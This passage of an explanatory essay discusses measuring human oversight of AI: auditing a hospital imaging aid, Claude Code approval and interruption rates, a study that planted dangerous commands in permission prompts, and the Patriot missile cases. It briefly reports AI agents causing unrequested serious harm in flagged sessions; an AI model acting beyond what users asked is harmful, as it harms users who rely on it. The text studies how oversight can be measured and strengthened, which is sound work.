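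Incident records have a similar weakness. Razin and Alexander note that in early 2022 people trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop autonomous vehicles, and that its cars accounted for 91% of crashes involving self-driving technology. They blame over-trust. That may be partly right, but a share of crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how far each company's cars drove with the technology switched on and what the drivers were doing.

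An audit gives better evidence. The hospital samples past decisions and asks two radiologists to read each scan without seeing the aid's answer or the original doctor's. For some patients, later biopsies or scans will give a more definite answer.

It is tempting to audit only the overrides, because they are few and visibly contentious. But a doctor's over-reliance is hidden among the answers she accepted. Suppose doctors accept 9,300 answers in a month and override 700, and the hospital audits 200 of each:

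| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 9,300 | 700 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 |
| Aid wrong, in the audit | 12 | 69 |
| Aid wrong, estimated for all | 558 | about 241 |

The audit found 81 errors by the aid, of which doctors had accepted 12, or 15%. That figure is misleading because the hospital audited more than a quarter of the overrides but only about 2% of the acceptances. Scaling up both samples gives an estimated 558 accepted errors out of 799, or 70%. This estimate is still rough, because finding 12 errors in 200 audited acceptances is consistent with about 330 to 950 accepted errors in the month. The hospital should therefore pool several months of data before it acts on a small change.

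### Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as giving answers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before acting, so its logs record a great many small decisions about whether to let it proceed.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

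An approval rate can't show whether users check prompts carefully. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts ask users to approve a dangerous command. A careful user refuses all 10, plus 290 harmless commands that she doesn't want. A careless user refuses 300 at random and will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of prompts. Recording how long each prompt stays on screen would help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second, although a slow click doesn't prove that someone read the command.

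The rate also leaves out people who no longer receive prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A user who skipped every check would not count toward the 97%, even though she relies on the agent more than anyone who answers prompts.

Interruptions are another sign of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

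This is plausible, but the experienced users may differ from new users in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. Such people were probably professional programmers from the start. Following the same people over time would separate the effect of experience from these other differences. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

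Users don't always interrupt because they distrust the system. In Anthropic's sample, Claude itself classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing context or corrections, 17% as responses to Claude being slow or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help. A low interruption rate doesn't mean there are no problems, since users may not be watching.

Logs can overstate supervision too. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic calls such figures upper bounds, because its classifier sometimes found a human where there was none. But logs can also miss supervision, because a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

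Testing whether supervision works requires looking at outcomes. Anthropic did this for sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. But users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are unusual by definition, so these percentages don't measure how often either mode leads to harm in general.

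### Planted errors

Evaluators can test directly whether people catch errors by inserting a known one. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what it called a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

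Testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop could reflect fatigue or habit, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful throughout. Randomly assigning when the command appeared would distinguish between these explanations.

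The testers worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little at stake, and real users might be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands. If the testers refused 3% of them, the rate for prompts in general, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some degree (a *d′* of about 0.8) but were far too willing to approve. If they refused 14% of harmless commands as well, they could not tell the difference. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

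The hospital could also plant errors, but it must not put patients at risk. It should add an old scan with a known diagnosis to a doctor's list and pair it with a wrong answer from the aid. It should never alter the aid's answer for a current patient. The system should reveal the test as soon as the doctor submits her reading, so that no false report reaches a patient's record. Reading old scans takes time that current patients need, which is a reason to plant few.

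If doctors catch around 30% of the aid's errors, it takes about 80 planted scans to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. Spread over a month of 10,000 scans, those would raise the aid's apparent error rate from 8% to just under 9%. Planting many more could lead doctors to distrust a good aid.

Consent is harder, because a doctor who knows which scan is a test will treat it differently. The hospital can tell doctors that planted scans will appear without saying when, and agree with them beforehand who sees the results. If managers used the results to discipline doctors, the doctors would have reason to hunt for the tests instead of reading the scans normally. Knowing that tests exist may also make doctors more careful. That would be welcome, but the measured rate might not hold if the hospital stopped planting errors, because doctors might then become less careful.

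### The Patriot system

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows what can happen when testers don't evaluate operators' trust. When it fired on the two friendly aircraft described earlier, its operators could have halted the launches or destroyed the interceptors in flight.

There had been earlier warnings about the Patriot. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to Razin and Alexander, it reportedly succeeded against most of the Iraqi missiles it engaged, but it failed to engage one that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. It also reportedly had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft, and an unpublished report predicted further trouble. The Army and its main contractor nevertheless praised the system's success, and its operators learned to trust it instead of questioning unusual readings.

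More flight tests and simulations like those the Army ran before 2003 might not have exposed the danger. If the system mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would probably make no mistakes in a few hundred simulated flights but about three in 30,000 wartime sorties. Safety would then depend on how the crews responded to those errors.

Testers could have measured that cheaply by planting false tracks in exercises and counting how many crews stopped the engagement. If 18 of 20 crews had let it go ahead, the Army would have known that human oversight was a weak safeguard, and it could have changed the training or the display before the war. Razin and Alexander say that many factors contributed to each shooting and that removing any one would have prevented it, so excessive trust was not the only cause.

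### After a model update

Doctors learn where a machine fails, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose doctors know that the aid is weak on portable scans, so they catch 75% of its errors there but only 10% of its errors on fixed scans. The vendor then releases a new version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 800 fixed scans | 32 | 48 |
| Errors on 200 portable scans | 48 | 2 |
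| Accuracy | 92% | 95% |
| Errors that doctors accept | 41 | 44 |

The update would have passed a test of the machine alone, because the new version makes 30 fewer errors. But slightly more errors get past the doctors, because most of the new version's errors occur where the doctors have stopped checking.

The hospital should therefore run both versions on the same old scans before switching and list the cases where their answers differ. If the new version makes errors on different kinds of cases, the hospital should change the notes on the display, tell the doctors, and repeat a short trial or a round of planted scans. Doctors could take a long time to notice the change themselves. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches for which users let Claude Code work uninterrupted nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, but the increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came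 out. Many things influence that figure, including the difficulty of the work, but it is consistent with people adjusting gradually to a product and not to each new model.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

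These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
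| AI covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's aid would probably have the later date, because EU product law covers medical devices. For Annex III uses, a system on the market before the deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so a large enough update could bring it under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

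The clause on automation bias requires that people be aware of the bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to catch errors. It sets no limit on how many wrong outputs they may accept, and it does not mention under-reliance. A provider might try to meet it by adding a page to the manual. The trial of health warnings gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, since participants became warier but no surer of when to use AI.

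The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain automation bias to a radiologist, but the hospital decides how many scans she has to read in an hour. If the hospital wants evidence that oversight works, it should ask the provider what share of wrong outputs radiologists accepted in a trial, then measure the same share at its own workload by planting errors.
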